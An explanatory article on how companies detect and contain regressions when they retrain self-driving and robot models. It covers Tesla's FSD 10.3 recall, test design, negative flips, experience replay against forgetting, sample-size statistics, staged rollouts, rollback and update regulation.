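A company can catch a bad model in tests before release, or in a staged release that puts it on a small part of the fleet first. In October 2021, Tesla released version 10.3 of Full Self-Driving (FSD) with a fault that its tests had missed but that appeared in the first cars within hours. The cause was a communication fault between two chips, not bad training data, but a company would have to notice and withdraw a badly retrained model in much the same way.

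### Version 10.3

Tesla's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), gives a timeline of the update. Tesla sent it to drivers in its early-access programme late on Saturday 23 October. On Sunday morning, drivers began to report false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking. Within hours Tesla cancelled the update on cars that hadn't installed it. On the others, it switched off collision warning and automatic braking, restored earlier software, or did both. By that evening its engineers could reproduce the fault. They began sending out a corrected version on Monday morning, and on Tuesday Tesla decided to declare a recall.

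The fault appeared when a car woke from one of two parked modes in which one of its chips had been in low power. The connection between the chips could then fail, and the networks that process video ran irregularly. The software sometimes calculated a negative speed for another vehicle, as if that vehicle were moving backwards, and the car braked. Running recorded video through the same networks on a server probably wouldn't have revealed the fault, because the server doesn't have the car's two chips or its parked modes.

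Some drivers reported constant emergency braking even at a safe distance from the car ahead, according to The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update*. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. It recalled 11,704 cars, about 1% of the Teslas on the road, and an amended NHTSA filing in December raised the number to 11,728. Tesla had received 39 customer reports that were or might have been related, about one for every 300 recalled cars. If it had released the update to only 300 cars first, it might have received a single report and dismissed it as an oddity.

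Digital Trends' *Tesla pulls latest Full Self-Driving beta less than a day after release* reports that Elon Musk defended the release by writing that it was "impossible to test all hardware configs in all conditions" inside the company. That is a fair argument for a staged release, but the early testers here were customers on public roads.

### Four kinds of test before release

Engineers can replay recorded scenes through the new model and compare its output with the old model's. This takes few resources, and they can repeat it exactly. But the recording doesn't change in response to the new model's decisions. If the new model would have braked two seconds earlier, the recorded car still carries on as it did, and later frames show a situation the new model would have avoided.

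In a closed-loop simulation, like the one Tesla built, each action the model takes changes what it sees next. Simulators that reconstruct recorded scenes depend on what the cameras originally captured and cope poorly with new or fast-changing scenes (*NVIDIA OmniDreams*, 2026). Simulators that generate video can go beyond the recording. Waymo (2026) describes one that can send the car along a completely different route, for example to check whether it could safely have driven on instead of giving way, and can also generate unusual events such as an encounter with an elephant. How far engineers should trust the results depends on how well the simulator predicts situations that were rare or absent in its training data.

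A third kind of test is a fixed set of past failures, like the tests Tesla made from its networks' wrong predictions. Every new version has to pass them, so an old bug can't return unnoticed. But engineers usually train the model on clips of those failures too, so it may pass because it has memorized those streets, as the driving models in the NAVSIM experiments did. A fairer test uses similar scenes the company kept out of training.

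The last kind of test is a side-by-side trial, in which the old and new models attempt the same real task from the same starting positions. It is the only one of the four that includes real friction, objects and the robot's own hardware, and it is by far the slowest. Even a small evaluation on real robots takes hours or days, according to West's *The data layer tax for robot learning*, a post from a company that sells data tools to robotics teams. Many teams therefore rely on indirect measures, such as how jerky a recorded movement is, which don't show whether the trained policy is any better.

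### When a better score hides new mistakes

*Positive-Congruent Training* introduced a useful term for what these tests should look for. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measures negative flips as a share of all test cases, because a better average can conceal them. Suppose engineers run both models on 1,000 recorded scenes:

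| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 920 | 30 |
| Old model wrong | 40 | 10 |

A retrained model might raise the test score from 95% to 96% but fail in 30 scenes that the old model handled. If all 30 show the same kind of junction, the update will make the cars worse for customers who live near one.

Retraining on more data can make a model fail on cases it used to get right, even if nothing else about the model changes. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found these failures, called negative flips, in text classifiers whose overall accuracy had improved with more training data. Blending the old model's parameters with the new one's reduced the flips by up to a factor of three and kept the gain in accuracy. Predicting the flips seems to be harder. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version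 Updates* (2026) looked for a measurement that would show in advance which correct answers a language-model update would break, and found none that worked in general, so engineers have to rerun the old cases.

On real robots, the old and new models' results will sometimes differ by chance. If both models succeed 90% of the time and their failures are unrelated, the old one will succeed and the new one fail in 9% of paired trials, even though the new model is no worse. The reverse will happen in another 9%. Engineers therefore have to compare the two percentages and repeat the trials in which the results differed.

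### Forgetting, and how old data prevents it

A model can also lose a whole skill, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, when engineers continue its training on new recordings alone. The weighted sum that training minimises then gives the old tasks zero weight, so nothing stops the parameters from moving to values that ruin performance on those tasks. Retraining from the beginning on the entire store after every batch avoids this, but becomes very expensive as the store grows.

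*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on real robot arms. The researchers taught π0.5 five tasks in turn, using 500 demonstrations of each, then tested the final model on all five. The scores below are out of 100 and include partial credit for completed steps.

| Training | Stack bowls | Hang cup | Press button | Fold towel | Push box | Average |
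|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 100 | 97.5 | 100 | 52 | 85 | 86.9 |
| One after another, new data only | 20 | 0 | 20 | 32 | 85 | 31.4 |
| One after another, some old data mixed in | 100 | 95 | 100 | 96 | 95 | 97.2 |
| All five together | 97.5 | 95 | 33.3 | 92 | 95 | 82.6 |

After training on new data only, the robot could still push the box, the last task it had learned, but it could no longer hang the cup at all. Mixing in old recordings, called experience replay, prevented almost all of this loss. Results were similar on five two-armed tasks, averaging 38.3 without replay and 97.2 with it.

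Replay also beat training on all the tasks together (joint training) for the same number of steps. Most of the gap comes from the button task, and without it replay averages 96.5 and joint training 94.9. But on the five two-armed tasks, joint training averaged only 83.2 and did worse than replay on every one. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between tasks that the model learns at the same time. Their comparison doesn't show whether joint training would catch up if it ran for longer.

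Zhu and colleagues found that a small replay store of old data was enough to keep a model's scores on earlier tasks from falling. They measured how much those scores changed, on average, between the time the model learned each task and the end of training. With a store of 0.2% the scores fell by 9 points, and with 2% they stayed level. By the published procedure, the 2% store held only two episodes of each earlier task by the time the model learned the fifth. How often the training program used the old data mattered more than the size of the store. The scores fell by 21 points when 5% of training batches came from the store and rose slightly when 20% did. At 50% the old tasks improved further, but the model learned new ones less well.

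Simulated experiments also show the importance of replay, the reuse of old data during retraining. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), π0's success on the earlier tasks in one set fell by about 70 percentage points without replay and hardly changed with it. With only 2% of the old data, large pretrained models lost 10 to 20 points on average, compared with 40 to 50 for small models trained from scratch. A few more training steps could restore many of the lost skills, which suggests that the models had kept much of the knowledge behind them.

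A fleet operator also has to decide which old recordings to keep. Zhu and colleagues gave every earlier task an equal share of the stored data. If a company kept a random 2% of all recordings, a site with 50 episodes would contribute about one, and its robots could be the first to get worse. Keeping an equal share from each site would protect small sites better.

Retraining can also go wrong when the scale used for movements changes. Engineers usually convert movements to a standard range before training. If new robots with a longer reach stretch that range, an output of 0.5 that used to mean 5 cm might now mean 10 cm. Zhu and colleagues got the best results when they kept the scale they had set for the first task.

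### The cost of detecting a small drop

Suppose a picking arm succeeds 98% of the time and a retrained model succeeds only 96% of the time. At 1,000 picks an hour, that doubles the failures from 20 to 40. The number of trials that engineers need with each model to detect such a drop is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 0.98 and 0.96, $n$ is about 1,140. A larger difference is easier to detect. For success rates of 60% and 70%, *Physical AI* gives about 356 trials per policy.

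A warehouse arm could make 1,140 picks in a little over an hour. One of AgiBot's phone-packing robots, at four minutes an episode, would need 76 hours to run that many trials of each model. All 96 robots together could have tested both models in about an hour and a half. The researchers ran 120 trials of each version, which gave them an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 98% to about 89%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller drop.

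Many robot tests are much smaller still. *RoboLab* (2026) puts the uncertainty at about 30 percentage points either way for ten trials with a success rate near 50%, and recommends at least 100 trials per task for close comparisons. Even a policy that succeeds in 20 of 20 attempts could have a true success rate of 83%. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17, which still left an 11% chance that the second policy was actually better.

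Engineers can compare the old and new models in fewer trials by testing both from the same starting positions and counting how often each succeeds where the other fails. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives 57 matched pairs as the number needed to detect a 20-point difference in success rate. The saving depends on how much the two models' failures overlap, and there is none if the failures are unrelated. If the new model fails wherever the old one did and also in another 2% of trials, about 390 pairs would reveal the drop from 98% to 96%.

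Two other methods let engineers run slightly fewer trials. *Physical AI* describes a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which cut the number of trials by up to 32%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a way to combine real and simulated trials that saves up to a quarter of the real trials when the two agree closely, and none when they don't. All these calculations also assume that the trials are independent, so a thousand picks by one robot from one bin under one lamp provide less evidence than a thousand independent trials would.

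A retrained model can be worse than the old one even when a test finds no significant drop in its success rate. With 200 trials per model, engineers would detect a drop from 98% to 96% only about one time in five. A company that releases every model unless a small test finds a significant drop will release many that are slightly worse, and several small drops can add up to a large one.

### What the first cars can reveal

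Staged release provides far more exposure than any laboratory. If a fault occurs at random, on average $\lambda$ times per mile, the chance of seeing none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. This falls to 5% when $\lambda n$ is about 3. So if the first group drives $n$ miles without an event, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

A first group of 5,000 cars, each driving 30 miles a day, would cover 150,000 miles a day. The table compares that group with a release to every car at once, for which it uses the roughly 29 million miles a day that Tesla's customers drove with FSD in April 2026.

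| The fault occurs once every | Expected on day one, 5,000 cars | Days for a 95% chance of one sighting | Expected on day one, all cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 15 | less than 1 | 2,900 |
| 100,000 miles | 1.5 | 2 | 290 |
| 1 million miles | 0.15 | 20 | 29 |
| 10 million miles | 0.015 | 200 | 2.9 |

The first group quickly exposes common faults and limits the damage they do. A fault that occurs once every 10,000 miles would cause 15 events on the first day instead of 2,900. But few companies will wait 200 days before widening a release, so most faults that occur once every 10 million miles will reach the whole fleet.

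The waiting times in the table are also optimistic, because they assume that the company recognises the first event as a fault in the new version. If the old version already caused the same problem every 100,000 miles and the new one causes it twice as often, the first group would need about eight days to show the difference reliably. If the company learns of only one event in ten, all the waiting times become ten times as long. Automatic records of hard braking and takeovers are therefore more useful than customer reports, at least for faults that lead to one or the other.

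Waymo's school-bus fault shows how slowly a small fleet can reveal a problem. If all 12 citations known to Waymo came from the roughly 16 million miles driven between the first known event and the end of the update, the fleet received about one every 1.3 million miles. A first group of 5% of the fleet would have driven 100,000 miles in a week and had about a 7% chance of receiving a citation. Waymo itself would have had to detect any violations that did not lead to citations.

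For a rare situation, counting encounters works better than counting miles. If a car wrongly passes one stopped school bus in 100, 300 encounters give a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. Engineers could stage many of these encounters in a car park, in a session like the one Waymo held in Austin.

### Choosing the first group

The first group of cars won't expose a fault if they never encounter its cause, however far they drive. If every car in the group is in Phoenix, the company learns nothing about how the model handles snow. If the release is in July, the cars encounter few school buses. A backdoor stays hidden unless someone happens to present the cue that triggers it.

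A random selection from the whole fleet is better, but it can still be slow. Suppose a fault occurs only in one city, where 1% of the fleet works, and appears once every 10,000 miles on average. A random group of 5,000 cars would include about 50 from that city. Together they would drive 1,500 miles a day and need 20 days to have a 95% chance of encountering the fault at least once. With 500 cars from that city, the company would need two days. Because it doesn't know beforehand which city matters, it makes sense to include a reasonable number of machines from every city, hardware version and type of customer, even if small sites then make up a larger share of the first group than of the fleet.

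In 2021, Tesla released new versions of its driving software to its safest drivers first. According to Digital Trends, version 10.2 went to drivers with a perfect score on Tesla's own measure of safe driving, and version 10.3 to those who scored at least 99 out of 100. Careful drivers are a good group to start with because they are more likely to take over in time. But they may also drive on different roads or at different times, and they may step in before a mistake becomes visible. Their results can therefore make a version look safer than it will be for an average owner.

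A company can handle this conflict by releasing the new model first to trained staff or careful volunteers, then to a small random group, before the full release. The problem is easier in warehouses, where a company can run the new model on one arm in every building and compare it with the arm beside it. That comparison wouldn't reveal a traffic problem like the one at the crowded crossing, which appears only when most of the robots on a floor follow the new model.

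### Rolling back

Tesla responded to version 10.3 by stopping pending installations, switching off single features remotely and restoring an earlier version. A company has to prepare these measures in advance. Switching off automatic braking prevented false braking, but it also left some cars without automatic emergency braking for about a day.

Returning to the old model is safe only if it still works with the rest of the system. If engineers have since replaced a camera, changed the scale of the actions or updated the maps, the old model may perform worse than it used to. Going back also restores any problems the new version had fixed. When a fault occurs in only one kind of situation, a company can instead keep its machines out of that situation, as Waymo did when it restricted freeway driving.

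Rolling back a bad model doesn't remove the data it collected. Suppose a faulty version runs on 5% of the fleet for a week and those robots record 50,000 episodes. If the episodes stay in the central store, the next model may learn to imitate some of the faulty behaviour. Engineers can find these episodes only if they know which version produced each one. They may want to keep some, because correctly labelled failures can help train a critic, but they shouldn't let the model copy the faulty actions.

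They also have to find out why the model failed, or the next round of training may reproduce the fault. Tesla's engineers needed less than a day to trace version 10.3's braking to the two chips. Tracing a robot's mistake to particular training data is harder. West describes it as manual detective work across incompatible tools and file formats.

### What companies disclose

Tesla still releases new versions in waves but discloses little about how it decides to widen them. Teslarati reported a tracking service's estimate that the first wave of version 12 could reach 16,500 to 20,000 vehicles. *Tesla (TSLA) begins wide release of FSD v13 to HW4 vehicles* (Tesla Oracle, 2024) reports that version 13 spent more than two weeks with early-access customers before its wide release in December 2024. In 2026, Quartz reported that version 14.3 had gone to employees first and that Musk had said a wider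 release could follow by the end of the same week.

Tesla has introduced version 15 over a longer period. According to Electrek, Tesla told the bank JPMorgan in August 2026 that about 40% of the version's core technologies were already running in its robotaxis in Austin. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first customers received it on 21 November and that Tesla planned a wider release for December. Running parts of the software in Austin could expose faults in those parts, but not faults that depend on other cities or on how the parts work together.

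Tesla says that FSD version 15 reduces critical interventions by a factor of 25. Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, points out that the company hasn't given the starting rate or the driving conditions. Faisal cites an outside estimate of about 50,000 miles between critical interventions for the new version, which implies about 2,000 for the old one. If that is right, 5,000 cars would need about 75 critical interventions a day with the old version and three with the new. A few days of data from a first group of that size would be enough to test for such a large change, but Tesla hasn't published any.

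Waymo has described its procedure in much more detail. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that the company reviews before each release. They include cybersecurity, predicted collisions, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, compliance with traffic rules, and how often a car stops where it shouldn't. For predicted collisions, Waymo compares a release with human drivers and with its own earlier releases, so it does look for regressions. For some traffic rules, it can measure the success rate per encounter.

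The collision-avoidance criterion uses situations in which another road user does something dangerous. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo used such tests before it opened driverless services in Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo compares the software's result with that of a model of a human driver who is alert and watching the danger. It grades scenarios in groups, and each group has its own pass mark. Grading by group gives steadier results than grading single scenarios, but an improvement in one scenario can offset a negative flip in another.

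The people responsible for each criterion report to a steering committee of senior managers, which recommends a decision to a safety board. The board can approve or reject a release, limit its total mileage, divide that mileage among cities according to how ready the software is for each, and set the pace of the rollout. Favarò and colleagues say that no single criterion dominates the others, although single events have blocked releases in the past.

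They don't publish the pass marks, the size of the first group or how long it drives before the release widens. Waymo published the criteria three months before it finished the software that drove past stopped school buses, so the procedure failed to stop at least one serious regression. Without the pass marks and test results, outsiders can't tell whether the tests left out that situation, included it too rarely, or produced a warning that Waymo judged acceptable.

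The rest of the industry hasn't settled these questions either. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that companies don't agree on how to show that a system is ready. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies developing automated driving, found that engineers' most basic difficulty was deciding whether they had enough evidence for a release. None of those interviewed had a generally effective solution.

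Robot companies have published less about how they test and release retrained models. Nomagic's public accounts of its tests don't give a pass mark or a rule for withdrawing a version. A company that used a training system like AgiBot's in a warehouse with customers waiting would need to add a separate step to freeze one version, test it and release only that version.

### Rules on updates

UN Regulation 156 has set rules for vehicle software updates since 2021 in Europe, Japan and other places that apply it. Manufacturers need a certified management system that records which software a vehicle has and checks whether an update affects safety or anything the authorities approved. If an installation fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. That requirement wouldn't have helped with version 10.3, which installed correctly and then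 made cars brake for no reason. The regulation doesn't require a staged release.

The United States doesn't approve vehicle software before release. Instead, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must declare a recall, and NHTSA holds that this applies even if the company has already fixed the defect over the internet. Shortly before version 10.3, the agency complained that Tesla had updated Autopilot in September to recognise parked emergency vehicles better but hadn't declared a recall (Morris, 2021). Less than two weeks after Morris's article, Tesla recalled the cars with version 10.3, although almost all of them already had the corrected software. The agency said it would keep talking to Tesla to make sure the company promptly acknowledged safety defects (Claims Journal, 2021).

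A recall of this kind repairs few cars, but it creates a public record of the cause, the dates and the number of vehicles. Most of what outsiders know about version 10.3 and Waymo's school-bus fault comes from such records. These records appear only after cars with the fault are on the road, and only if the company or the agency decides the fault is a safety defect.

Newer rules require more evidence beforehand. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027. Manufacturers must show through credible tests and structured evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also submit their safety management to audits, monitor vehicles in service and report on their performance. Xinhua's *UN official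 hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) explains that these duties last for the system's whole life, so they also matter for models that a company retrains after the first approval. Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States have endorsed the rules, but they won't bind anyone in the United States unless its government writes them into its own regulations.

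These rules cover only road vehicles. A warehouse operator has to rely on its contract with the supplier, and on general machinery and workplace safety law, if it wants advance notice of a retrained model, a trial on one robot arm, or the right to return to the old version.
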